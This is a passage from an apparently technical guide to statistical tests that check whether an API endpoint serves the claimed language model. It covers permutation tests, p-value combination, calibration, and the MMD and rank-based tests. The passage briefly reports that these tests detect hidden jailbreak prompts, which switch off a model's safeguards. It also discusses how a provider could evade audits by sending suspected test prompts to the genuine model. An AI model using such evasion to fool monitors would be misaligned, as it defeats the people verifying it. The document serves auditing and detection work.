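In the "42" examples, the verifier knew the claimed model's answer probabilities and could calculate the threshold from the binomial formula. Real tests often compare whole texts or several probes at once. For these, the verifier must first work out the test statistic's null distribution, which is how the statistic is distributed when the endpoint serves the claimed model. A verifier who gets this distribution wrong will accuse honest providers more or less often than promised.

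### Simulating an honest endpoint

The most direct method is to simulate an endpoint that serves the claimed model by sampling from the reference. Gao and colleagues draw two sets of answers from the reference, treat one as the endpoint's, and compute the distance between them. They repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated distances at least as large as the distance observed for the real endpoint.

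Assuming an honest endpoint draws its answers independently from exactly the reference distribution, this controls false alarms but not misses. It also uses many reference answers. Comparing 250 answers with 250 others a thousand times would take 500,000 fresh answers, so the team resampled from a stored pool of up to 15,000 per prompt. A pool that size would be expensive to collect from an official endpoint that charges for each answer.

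When models were compared with themselves, the false-alarm rate was between 4% and 7%, depending on the model, against a target of 5%. One variant of the test, which counts only exact repeats of an answer, raised false alarms in 1–2% of cases on Wikipedia prompts in a single language, but in 5% on programming prompts. The likely reason is that long passages of prose rarely repeat, so the statistic takes only a few distinct values and no threshold gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, as with the "42" test at 10 queries. A rate below 5% is within the target, but the test then has less power to detect a different model than it would at 5%.

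### Shuffling the two samples

A permutation test needs no reference answers beyond those in the comparison itself. The verifier pools the endpoint's answers with the reference's, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the statistic each time. If both sources serve the same model, the labels "endpoint" and "reference" are arbitrary, so the statistic from the real split should look like those from the random splits. A verifier who sends each probe a fixed number of times should shuffle answers only within each probe. The test assumes that the answers are interchangeable when the endpoint serves the claimed model, so cached answers would invalidate it.

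Suppose that $b$ of $w$ random shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that, when the shuffles are all distinct and differ from the real split, the exact p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{w+1}$$

The smallest possible p-value with 99 shuffles is therefore 0.01, and a verifier who wants to report 0.001 needs at least 999. Many programs compute $b/w$ instead, which can be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) finds that published p-values from such tests are usually too small by about $1/w$. With 20 shuffles, a verifier who rejects whenever $b/w\le0.05$ rejects if at most one shuffle matches the real statistic. For an honest endpoint, this happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles, the probability falls to 5.1%, close to the intended 5%.

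More shuffles don't help if the samples are tiny. Three answers from each source can be split into two equal groups in only 20 ways, and swapping the groups doesn't change the distance between them, so the p-value can't go below 2/20, or 0.1. With four answers from each source, there are 70 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029.

Gao and colleagues warn that shuffling may have less statistical power than simulating from the reference, although both methods showed the same trends in their experiments.

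### Using a known null distribution

Some statistics have a null distribution that mathematicians worked out long ago. Miao and colleagues sort the answers to each probe into categories and compare the endpoint's counts with the reference's using Pearson's chi-squared statistic. If $n_{e,z}$ is the number of times source $e$ gave answer $z$, and $\mu_{e,z}$ is the number expected if both sources share the pooled proportions, then

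$$\chi^2=\sum_{e}\sum_{z}\frac{(n_{e,z}-\mu_{e,z})^2}{\mu_{e,z}}$$

When the endpoint serves the claimed model and the expected counts are large, this statistic approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with $C-1$ degrees of freedom, where $C$ is the number of categories. The verifier needs one reference sample and no simulation.

The condition about large counts is easy to violate. Suppose the verifier compares 50 endpoint answers with 1,000 stored ones, the sizes that Miao and colleagues use, and the answers fall into ten categories. The 5% threshold is then 16.9. If an answer occurs only once among all 1,050 and is in the endpoint's sample, it adds 20 to the statistic, which is enough to cause a rejection. When the endpoint is honest, each answer that occurs only once has a 4.8% chance of being in its sample. If two of the ten categories contain just one answer each, the probe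 rejects an honest endpoint at least 9.3% of the time. The verifier can avoid this by merging rare answers before the test or by computing the p-value from repeated shuffling of answers between the two samples.

In their own experiments, the average p-value for honest endpoints was between 0.5 and 0.63. A valid test gives an average of about 0.5, so this is reassuring, but the average is only weak evidence of how often the p-value falls below 0.05.

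The promised 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible reference samples, so the actual rate can differ when the verifier stores one sample and reuses it. Suppose the verifier runs a two-sided test on the "42" probe with 50 endpoint answers, and the stored share of "42"s is two standard errors from the true share. An error at least that large occurs in about one in twenty reference samples. If the reference has 1,000 answers, honest endpoints then fail about 7% of audits. If it has only 50, they fail about 22%, and that rate persists until someone collects a new reference.

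### Combining several probes

With five probes the verifier has five p-values and needs one verdict. The simplest rule, named after Bonferroni, rejects if the smallest p-value is at most $\alpha/5$. It keeps the false-alarm rate within $\alpha$ however the probes depend on each other. Fisher's method adds up the evidence as $-2\sum_j\ln p_j$, which follows a chi-squared distribution with $2J$ degrees of freedom if the $J$ p-values are independent. The Cauchy combination test, which Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, introduced and Miao and colleagues use, turns each p-value into a score and averages the scores:

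$$T=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

A p-value of 0.5 scores zero, 0.1 scores 3.1 and 0.004 scores about 80, so one very small p-value dominates the average. The three rules can disagree on the same data:

| Five p-values | Bonferroni | Fisher | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
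| 0.1 on every probe | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Fisher's method is best at detecting a substitute that differs slightly on every probe, while the other two suit a substitute that differs clearly on one probe. All three control false alarms and use no extra reference answers. The verifier has to pick a method before seeing the p-values, because picking the one that gives the smallest combined p-value raises the false-alarm rate.

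Probes can be dependent even when the verifier sends each request separately, for instance if they all pass through the same overloaded server. This dependence affects Fisher's method most. If all five p-values were always identical, Fisher's 5% test would reject whenever that shared value was below 0.16, a false-alarm rate of 16%. Bonferroni would reject 1% of the time and Cauchy exactly 5%. *Combining p-values from various statistical methods for microbiome data* found that Fisher's method failed to control false alarms on correlated p-values, while the Cauchy test controlled them better.

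The Cauchy test is exact when the p-values are independent or completely dependent, and approximate in between. Liu and Xie prove that the approximation holds for very small p-values. In *Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test*, Ota (2026) studied the ordinary 5% level and found false-alarm rates above 15% under weak correlation. Those simulations combined at least 20,000 one-sided p-values, so they are weak evidence about a combination of five chi-squared tests. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023) shows that negatively correlated p-values make the Cauchy test too cautious, because high and low scores cancel.

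For an audit with few probes, inaccurate individual p-values are probably a bigger worry. *Evaluating the Cauchy combination test for count data* (Alsulami and Liverani, 2025) combined independent tests on skewed counts, using a normal approximation for each test. With 10 tests, the Cauchy rule's false-alarm rate stayed between 4.4% and 5.0%. With 50 tests on the most skewed counts, its rate fell to 2.2%, while the rate for a close relative of Bonferroni's rule rose to 7.2% and the rate for Fisher's rule stayed near 5%.

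The Cauchy score also has a weakness when p-values are close to 1. A p-value of 0.99 scores −32, which can cancel real evidence from another probe. In the algorithm that Miao and colleagues published, a probe gets a p-value of exactly 1 if every answer from both endpoints is identical, and its score is then minus infinity. Unless the software handles this case separately, one such probe makes the tested endpoint pass regardless of the results from the other four.

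### Taking a quantile of honest scores

All these methods assume that an honest endpoint matches the reference exactly. A verifier who expects small harmless differences can score endpoints known to be honest and set the threshold near the top of their scores. If the new endpoint is exchangeable with the $n$ known ones, meaning that it is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, it will score above all of them with probability $1/(n+1)$. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 5% therefore requires at least 19 honest endpoints, and a rate of at most 1% requires at least 99. The verifier has to run the full set of queries on each one.

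The promised false-alarm rate again holds only on average across calibration samples. Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026), in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, calibrated a watermark detector on 200 unmarked texts with a target rate of 5%, then measured the rate on 800 others. Over 20 random splits it averaged 4.8% but ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Sampling alone would produce about 1.7 points, so the spread doesn't point to a fault in the detector. Two hundred texts are too few to locate the cutoff for the top 5% of scores precisely, and halving the spread due to calibration would take four times as many.

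Honest endpoints also come in groups, for example when one company hosts ten of them on the same software. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) proves that in large samples, grouping endpoints in sets of $m$ multiplies the variance of the share below the threshold by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how strongly members of a group tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. With 200 endpoints in groups of ten and $\rho=0.3$, the factor is 3.7, so the estimated share is about as precise as one from 54 independent endpoints.

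### Tuning on labelled pairs

A verifier with answers from many models can label each comparison as "same model" or "different models" and choose the threshold that best separates the two groups. It can use the threshold at which the rates of false alarms and missed substitutes are equal (the equal error rate), or the one with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of honest endpoints accepted and the share of substitutes rejected. Both methods need reference answers from every model in the collection and assume that future substitutes will resemble the ones in it. Neither method holds the false alarm rate to a level chosen in advance.

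Accuracy is overestimated when it is measured on the same data used to set the threshold. For example, a test that gives honest endpoints and substitutes scores from the same distribution can't tell them apart, so its true balanced accuracy is 50%. With 16 of each, however, the threshold that best separates them will show a balanced accuracy of about 60% on average. The remedy is to fix the threshold first and then measure accuracy on new data, as a study of token counts in a later section does.

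An average can hide how often a test wrongly rejects the claimed model, and this false alarm is the error that matters most to a provider. Miao and colleagues report "detection success", the share of correct verdicts averaged equally over 16 served models, only one of which is the claimed model. A test that rejected every endpoint would score 93.75%. With 10 answers per probe, their test scored lower than that for GLM-5.3, at 91.5%. With 50 answers, it scored above 99.5% for all four models they examined, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%.

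### How sure is a measured error rate?

The knowledge-boundary test of Fang and colleagues raised no false alarms in 16 honest controls. If the true false-alarm rate were $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent controls would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of $n=16$ controls raises a false alarm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate is 17%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 controls without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

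Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, build this uncertainty into a threshold for a related problem. A developer plants a stylistic pattern in a model and later looks for it in a suspect model's answers, so a false positive means wrongly claiming ownership. They tested three unmarked models on 100 questions each and found the pattern in none of the answers, which gives an upper limit of 2.95% on each model's rate. They did not pool the results into 0 out of 300, which would have lowered the limit to 1%, because pooling assumes that all three models have the same rate. They then used Hoeffding's inequality to set a threshold of 22 matches in 100 new answers, with a permitted false-positive rate of 0.1%. This is very cautious, since the exact binomial formula allows a threshold of 10 under the same assumptions and would catch more copies. The higher threshold still does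 not protect against an unmarked model that naturally produces the pattern more often than the three tested.

### Thousands of pairs from a few hundred models

Comparing every model with every other in Bruckner's collection of 165 gives 13,530 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each model appears in 164 of them. If one model's answers are typical of many others, that model alone can produce many near matches. Applying the formula above to 13,530 "trials" would therefore greatly overstate the certainty about the miss rate. There is much less data on false alarms, since there are only 165 models to compare with themselves.

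*Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) measured the effect in image recognition, where the system decides whether two pictures show the same object. A "false accept" in that setting corresponds to a miss in model testing. The usual method sets the threshold at a quantile of the scores of all non-matching pairs. On real images, the resulting false-accept rate reached 2.87 times its target. A stricter method adds a 95% confidence bound that treats the pairs as independent. The bound should fail in 5% of calibration samples, but with 3,000 or more identities it typically failed in 42%, and in the worst case in 55%. The failure rate rose with the number of identities because the number of pairs grows much faster, which makes the bound more overconfident.

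Khazem also gives a correction. Let $\kappa$ be the variance of the individual identities' false-accept rates divided by the square of their mean. For $m$ identities and a false-accept rate $\alpha$, the standard error is larger than the independent-pairs formula gives by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{2(m-2)\,\kappa\,\alpha}{1-\alpha}}$$

In the image data, $\kappa$ ranged from 0.4 to 3 at a rate of 1%. If language models were similar, Bruckner's 13,530 pairs would be equivalent to between 1,200 and 5,800 independent trials. A verifier can avoid relying on the formula by using each model in only one pair. That gives 82 independent pairs, and the lowest miss rate the verifier can then promise is 1/83, or 1.2%.

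Khazem's COVE method does better by also comparing the two items under test with the calibration items. It ranks the similarity of the tested pair in a list that includes all the calibration pairs and every pair made of one tested item and one calibration item. It declares a match only if the tested pair ranks in the top $\alpha$ of this list. In the experiments, the measured false-accept rate was almost exactly the promised rate. For hosted models, this method would require no extra queries to the endpoint if every model in the collection had answered the same probes.

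The guarantee applies only if the impostor is a new model drawn at random from the same population. A provider who wants to save money will more likely choose a smaller model from the claimed model's family, and Khazem explicitly excludes deliberate look-alikes.

### What the errors cost

Nothing in statistics singles out 5% as the right false-alarm rate. Let $q$ be the share of endpoints that cheat, $c_F$ the cost of a false accusation and $c_M$ the cost of a miss. The expected cost per endpoint is $(1-q)\,c_F$ times the false-alarm rate plus $q\,c_M$ times the miss rate. When the verifier knows the possible substitute, the cheapest rule is to reject the claim if the likelihood ratio satisfies

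$$\Lambda>\frac{(1-q)\,c_F}{q\,c_M}$$

The table applies this to the 30-query "42" test with the 0.3 substitute. The last two columns show the results each threshold would give for 1,000 endpoints, 50 of which serve the substitute.

| The verifier assumes | Reject if the ratio exceeds | "42"s at or below | Honest endpoints accused | Cheats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheat, equal costs | 1 | 13 | 46 | 2 |
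| 5% cheat, a miss costs ten times as much | 1.9 | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| 5% cheat, equal costs | 19 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 5% cheat, an accusation costs ten times as much | 190 | 9 | 1 | 21 |

The threshold in the first row also has the best balanced accuracy. Tuning for balanced accuracy therefore amounts to assuming that half of all providers cheat and that both errors are equally bad. Those assumptions may be acceptable to a customer deciding whether to switch relays, since a false alarm causes only some inconvenience. An auditor who publishes names should use a threshold from much further down the table.

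The auditor can also avoid most of the trade-off by testing twice. Suppose the first test rejects at 13 or fewer, and the auditor repeats the test with 30 new queries on every endpoint that fails, accusing only those that fail again. Of the 1,000 endpoints, the auditor would accuse about 2 honest ones and miss 4 cheats, using an average of 33 queries per endpoint instead of 30. This works only if the two tests fail independently. A bad reference sample, or an honest setting that the reference lacks, will produce the same false alarm both times, so the second test should also use a newly collected reference.

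## What can a test learn from ordinary text answers?

Most people use language models to write paragraphs, so a verifier may want to test an endpoint on paragraphs too. Paragraphs almost never repeat, so the verifier can't count answers as in the "42" test and has to turn the texts into numbers. Model Equality Testing, by Gao and colleagues, measures how much the endpoint's texts overlap with the reference's. The rank-based uniformity test, by Zhu and colleagues, uses a local copy of the claimed model to score how typical each text is.

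### Measuring the overlap between two sets of texts

Gao and colleagues use a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which the statistician Arthur Gretton and others developed into a two-sample test in 2012. It starts from a kernel, a function $k(y,y')$ that scores how similar two texts are. If the endpoint serves the claimed model, a text from the endpoint and a text from the reference should be as similar, on average, as two texts from the same source. The MMD measures how far the similarity across sources falls short of that:

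$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}\,k(y,y')+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y')$$

To estimate it for one prompt, the verifier collects $N$ answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ from the reference and $N$ answers $b_1,\dots,b_N$ from the endpoint:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\left[\sum_{i\ne j}k(a_i,a_j)+\sum_{i\ne j}k(b_i,b_j)\right]-\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}k(a_i,b_j)$$

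The first two sums leave out comparisons of an answer with itself, so the estimate for an endpoint that serves the claimed model averages zero and is often slightly negative. When the test uses several prompts, pairs of answers to different prompts count as zero.

The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. It takes its name from the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Suppose a prompt asks for three words about the weather, each word is one token, and the verifier collects three answers from each source:

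| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| warm and sunny | warm but windy |
| warm and dry | cold but dry |
| cold and sunny | cold but windy |

The three pairs of reference answers share 2, 2 and 1 words, an average of 5/3. The three pairs of endpoint answers share 1, 2 and 2, which is also 5/3. The nine pairs across the two columns share only 5 words in total, an average of 5/9. The estimate is therefore

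$$\tfrac53+\tfrac53-2\cdot\tfrac59\approx2.22$$

The second word is always "and" in one column and always "but" in the other, and it contributes 2 of the 2.22. The verifier can get a p-value by shuffling the six answers between the columns. There are ten ways to split them into two groups of three, and no other split gives a value as large, so the p-value is 0.1.

The Hamming kernel has a blind spot, because it compares the two models one position at a time. For a single prompt, the MMD works out as

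$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sum_i\sum_v\big[P(y_i=v)-Q(y_i=v)\big]^2$$

where $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose one model writes "warm and dry" or "cold and wet", half the time each, while another writes "warm and wet" or "cold and dry". Every word has the same frequency at every position in both, so the MMD is zero and no number of queries would separate them with this kernel.

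### Why counting identical texts fails

With enough answers, a kernel that scores 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others can detect any difference between two models. In the weather example, however, all six answers are different, so every term in the estimate is zero and the test gives no information about whether the models differ.

Longer answers make exact matches even rarer. Suppose two 50-token answers from the same model to the same prompt agree at each position with probability 0.7, independently. They agree on all 50 tokens about once in 56 million pairs. A sample of 250 answers, ten to each of 25 prompts, contains only 1,125 pairs that share a prompt, so an exact match is very unlikely. The Hamming kernel can still use all of these pairs because it counts matching positions, and each pair has about 35.

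Gao and colleagues compared an exact-match kernel with a Hamming kernel on Wikipedia prompts in five languages. With 250 queries, the exact-match kernel detected a watermarked model 4% of the time, a 4-bit model 5% and an 8-bit model 4%. The Hamming kernel detected them 100%, 93% and 79% of the time. The exact-match kernel did better on programming prompts, where identical answers are probably more common, and detected the three models 46%, 77% and 16% of the time. The Hamming kernel's rates were still higher, at 99%, 100% and 32%.

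Another experiment varied the length of the answers while keeping the budget at 250 queries. Tests that count whole answers gained a little power as the length rose from one token to five, then lost most of their power at longer lengths. The Hamming test held up best as answers got longer.

Two other kernels seem, in principle, better suited to text. One counts all the substrings that two answers share. Like exact matching, it can in theory detect any difference, but it is slow to compute and needed more queries than the Hamming kernel for most alterations. The other uses the Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. On Llama-3 8B, it detected the same three alterations only 14–16% of the time.

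### What 250 queries detected in 2024

In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues asked each model to continue 100-character fragments of Wikipedia articles. Each test used 25 prompts, answers of up to 50 tokens, a temperature of 1 and a 5% significance level. The reference was the model at full 32-bit precision. They ran each comparison 100 times to estimate the test's power and repeated the whole experiment with ten different sets of prompts.

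With an average of 10 answers per prompt, or 250 queries, the median power across the alterations was 77.4%. The results for individual models vary widely around that figure:

| Claimed model | Watermarked | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
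| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% |

A power of 6% or 8% is barely above the false-alarm rate, so passing this test is almost no evidence that a provider of Gemma-2 9B hasn't switched to an 8-bit version. For an open model, the verifier can measure the test's power beforehand by quantizing a local copy and running the test on it.

The choice of prompts also matters. In one set of runs, the test detected the 4-bit model 49% of the time with English prompts and every time with French ones. Gao and colleagues expected open-ended tasks to make testing harder, but found no such pattern. Power rose with the number of prompts, but they always sent ten queries per prompt, so more prompts also meant more queries. The experiment therefore doesn't show that spreading a fixed number of queries over more prompts increases power.

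The test was much weaker against 16-bit versions, and its power rose only slowly as the sample grew. Other tests could detect these versions every time when given enough answers, so the versions do differ, but the difference barely affects token frequencies at each position. This weakness hardly matters for most users, since 16-bit precision is a commonly accepted way to run a model.

To study fine-tuning, the team trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples, either from the same Wikipedia task or from a collection of code. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time, even for the model trained on code, although the test prompts were Wikipedia fragments. A verifier therefore doesn't need to guess what a provider trained the model on.

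The test was most reliable at detecting outright swaps. For these comparisons, it had to match characters instead of tokens because different models divide text into different tokens. This made the test somewhat less powerful, but it still detected swaps between model families in every run. Swaps within the Llama family were harder to detect. A provider has good reason to serve a smaller model than it claims, since doing so saves money. When the provider claimed Llama-3 70B but served the 8B version, the test detected the swap 98% of the time, but it detected the same downgrade in Llama-3.1 only 53% of the time.

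Because the MMD is a distance, it can also show which models resemble each other. Gao and colleagues found that models from one family usually cluster together, whatever their size. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used the distance to identify the parents of derived models and ranked the correct parent first in 14 of 22 cases.

These simulations are now mostly of historical interest because their models are long out of date. More recently, Fang and colleagues ran the test on 16 commercial endpoints and got one false alarm. They then varied the instructions, temperature and supporting documents on five models. The test caught all 60 substitutions, but it also rejected 29 of 30 endpoints that served the right model. Many of these rejections are arguably correct under the strict null hypothesis, because changing the temperature changes the distribution of answers. Gao and colleagues had found that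 the test detects a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1 in at least 97% of runs. But a verifier who only wants to know which model is running will count rejections of the right model as false alarms.

Small changes to a model remain difficult to detect from text answers. *Log Probability Tracking* created 290 altered versions of five models with up to 8 billion parameters, some changed only slightly, and ran the Hamming test on them with the usual 25 prompts and 10 answers per prompt. The test's area under the ROC curve was 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5. This score is the chance that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger distance than comparing the original with itself. For models altered by deleting weights, the score reached 0.9 only once half the weights were gone.

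### Ranking each answer against the claimed model's own

The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, needs only one answer to each prompt. The verifier feeds this answer through a local copy of the claimed model. At each position, the local model ranks the whole vocabulary by probability, given the prompt and the text so far. If the answer's $t$-th token has rank $R_t$, where 1 is the most likely token, the answer's log-rank score is

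$$s=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln R_t$$

An answer containing only the model's top choices scores 0, and lower-ranked tokens raise the score. For example, an answer with four tokens ranked 1st, 1st, 3rd and 2nd scores $(0+0+1.10+0.69)/4=0.45$.

This score means little on its own, because some prompts invite surprising words and others don't. The verifier therefore has the local model answer the same prompt $m$ times, scores those answers too, and finds where the endpoint's answer falls among them:

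$$r=\frac1m\Big(\#\{j:s_j<s\}+U\cdot\#\{j:s_j=s\}\Big)$$

$U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Suppose five of ten local answers score below 0.45, two score exactly 0.45 and three score above it. If $U$ is 0.3, the rank is $(5+0.3\times2)/10=0.56$.

If the endpoint serves the claimed model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the local answers. It is then equally likely to have any rank among them, so $r$ is uniform between 0 and 1, apart from a small rounding effect when $m$ is small. This requires the random tie-breaking, because many answers to predictable prompts would tie at a score of 0. Since $r$ is uniform for every prompt, the verifier can pool ranks from a hundred unrelated prompts and check whether they look uniform.

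For that check, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the $n$ ranks sorted from lowest to highest as $r_{(1)},\dots,r_{(n)}$,

$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_{(i)}-u_i\big)^2+\frac{1}{12n},\qquad u_i=\frac{i-\tfrac12}{n}$$

The $u_i$ are the values that perfectly even ranks would have. For four ranks they are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the actual ranks are 0.56, 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97, the statistic is 0.50. This exceeds the 5% threshold, which is about 0.46 in large samples and slightly lower in small ones. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 would give 0.02.

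High ranks mean the endpoint's words are more surprising than they should be, as one would expect from a different model. Low ranks mean the words are too predictable, which can happen if the provider has lowered the temperature.

Pooling ranks across prompts can hide a substitute. If its ranks all fell in the upper half for half of the prompts and in the lower half for the others, the pooled ranks could look uniform. Two models can also write different texts with the same distribution of log-rank scores. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that only a score giving every text its own value would rule this out, and that such a score is generally impractical.

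Log-rank was chosen because, in an experiment with five candidates, including the plain probability of the text, it best separated original models from altered ones. The experiment used the same three models as the later evaluation of the test, which may make the results look slightly better than they should, though the effect is probably small with only five candidates.

### How power depends on the share of substituted answers

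In the main experiments, each run of the rank test sent 100 real user messages to the endpoint, once each, and drew 100 local answers to every message. The messages came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Answers had at most 30 tokens, and the temperature was 0.5. The Hamming test also used 100 queries, split into ten prompts with ten answers each.

Zhu and colleagues let the provider answer a random share $q$ of the queries with the substitute model, varied $q$ from 0 to 1, and plotted each test's power against $q$. They summarised each curve by the area under it, which is the average power over all values of $q$. A test that never does better than its 5% false-alarm rate scores 0.05. A test that always detected the substitute when $q$ was above 40%, and never below that, would score about 0.6.

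| Substitute | Rank test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.892–0.895 | 0.766–0.802 |
| Gemma-2 9B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.858–0.893 | 0.753–0.816 |

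Both tests easily detected jailbreak prompts, which are instructions designed to switch off a model's safeguards, and the rank test did so even when the altered model gave only a small share of the answers. Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma.

The rank test also scored highest in swaps among five open models, and again on models that the team had fine-tuned on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers. It detected the fine-tuning within the first pass through those examples.

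The rank test's lead is less consistent on other kinds of prompts. Zhu and colleagues repeated the quantization experiment with programming and mathematics problems and report that the rank test performed best in seven of the eight cases where detection was feasible, but their table shows six. The Hamming test was better at detecting 4-bit Gemma and 8-bit Llama on programming problems.

A third method in the comparison shows why ranking within each prompt is useful. It pooled the same log-rank scores across prompts without ranking them first, then compared the endpoint's pool with the local model's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For 4-bit Gemma it scored 0.017, well below the 0.05 that a useless test would score with a correct threshold. This is probably because both pools contain the same prompts, so their scores match more closely than the standard threshold assumes, and the test almost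 never rejects anything.

### Does the case against repeated prompts hold up?

Zhu and colleagues rate the Hamming test as accurate and efficient but not robust against a dishonest provider. A provider who sees the same odd prompt ten times can guess that someone is testing the endpoint and send those requests to the genuine model. The rank test is harder to detect because it sends ordinary user messages and never repeats one. Avoiding repeats also protects it against a provider that stores answers and reuses them for identical prompts.

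The argument makes sense, but Zhu and colleagues' experiments don't test it. In the simulations, the provider picks the requests to substitute at random and never tries to detect a test. They also say they have not tried the rank test against a provider who knows how it works. Such a provider could, for example, use the genuine model wherever it expects the substitute's words to have unusual ranks.

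The experiments support the claim of higher power for the same number of queries, but that comparison counts only queries to the endpoint. The rank test also used 10,000 local answers and the local model's full ranking of the vocabulary, while the Hamming test used only text. More reference answers would probably not have made the Hamming test as powerful as the rank test, because it improved only slightly when Gao and colleagues gave it up to 40 times as many. Knowing the local model's probabilities may be the bigger advantage. The best of the tests that Gao and colleagues built on such probabilities outperformed their text-only counterparts below about 1,000 queries.

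The Hamming test is also sensitive to formatting. In one check by Zhu and colleagues, a missing space at the start of each answer shifted every later character by one position, and the test rejected every time. After they restored the space, it rejected in 21% of runs, about as often as the rank test.

Both tests rejected the correct model more often than intended when only the hardware changed. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on a different type of graphics chip, the rank test rejected them in 5.8–9.4% of runs and the Hamming test in 8.4–14.2%, against a target of 5%. They treat these results as a pass because they flag an endpoint only if a test rejects it in more than half of 500 repeated runs. A verifier who can run a test only once can't apply that rule, and would wrongly reject the model at the rates above.

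### What each test needs, and what a few dozen queries can do

| | Hamming test | Rank test |
|---|---|---|
| Needed from the endpoint | Several text answers per prompt | One text answer per prompt |
| Needed from the reference | Text answers | A local copy that reveals its token rankings |
| Works for closed models | Yes, with an official endpoint as reference | No |
| Queries per test in the main experiments | 250 | 100 |
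| Reference answers per test | 250, plus more if the verifier simulates the threshold | 10,000 |

The rank test's main limitation is that it needs a local copy of the model. Miao and colleagues rule it out for checking relays because many of the models that relays sell are closed. The test does not need the provider's help, however. *DiFR* (2025) points out that neither test requires the verifier and the provider to share a random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software draws. Without a shared seed, a verifier can check only whether the answers fit the right distribution.

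The main complaint about the Hamming test is that it takes so many queries, which makes it too expensive for continuous monitoring according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

Both papers concentrate on budgets of 100 queries or more, but the curves of Zhu and colleagues allow a rough estimate for smaller ones. If the substitute gives a share $q$ of the answers, the ranks deviate from uniform by $q$ times as much as under a full substitution. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures squared deviations, and Zhu and colleagues prove that for small deviations the required number of queries is inversely proportional to the squared deviation. So 100 queries against a share $q$ are about as informative as $100q^2$ queries against a full substitution. For example, the result for 100 queries against a 55% share approximates the result for 30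 queries against a full substitution. The MMD also shrinks with $q^2$, so the same conversion roughly applies to the Hamming test.

The table below applies this conversion to the 4-bit substitutes, assuming each power curve has the shape it would have for a normally distributed statistic. It gives the approximate number of queries needed to detect a full substitution 90% of the time at the 5% significance level.

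| 4-bit substitute | Rank test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 35 | 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 70 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 110 | 260 |

These figures are extrapolations and could easily be off by a factor of two. The same calculation gives fewer than ten queries for detecting a hidden jailbreak prompt with the rank test. It gives no usable figure for the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, because neither test did much better than chance even with 100 queries.

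## Do one-word answers identify a model with fewer queries?

If the verifier asks for a single word or number instead of a paragraph, answers repeat often, so the verifier can count how many times each one appears. Requests for a random word or number work well because language models answer them very predictably.

### Why "random" answers are predictable

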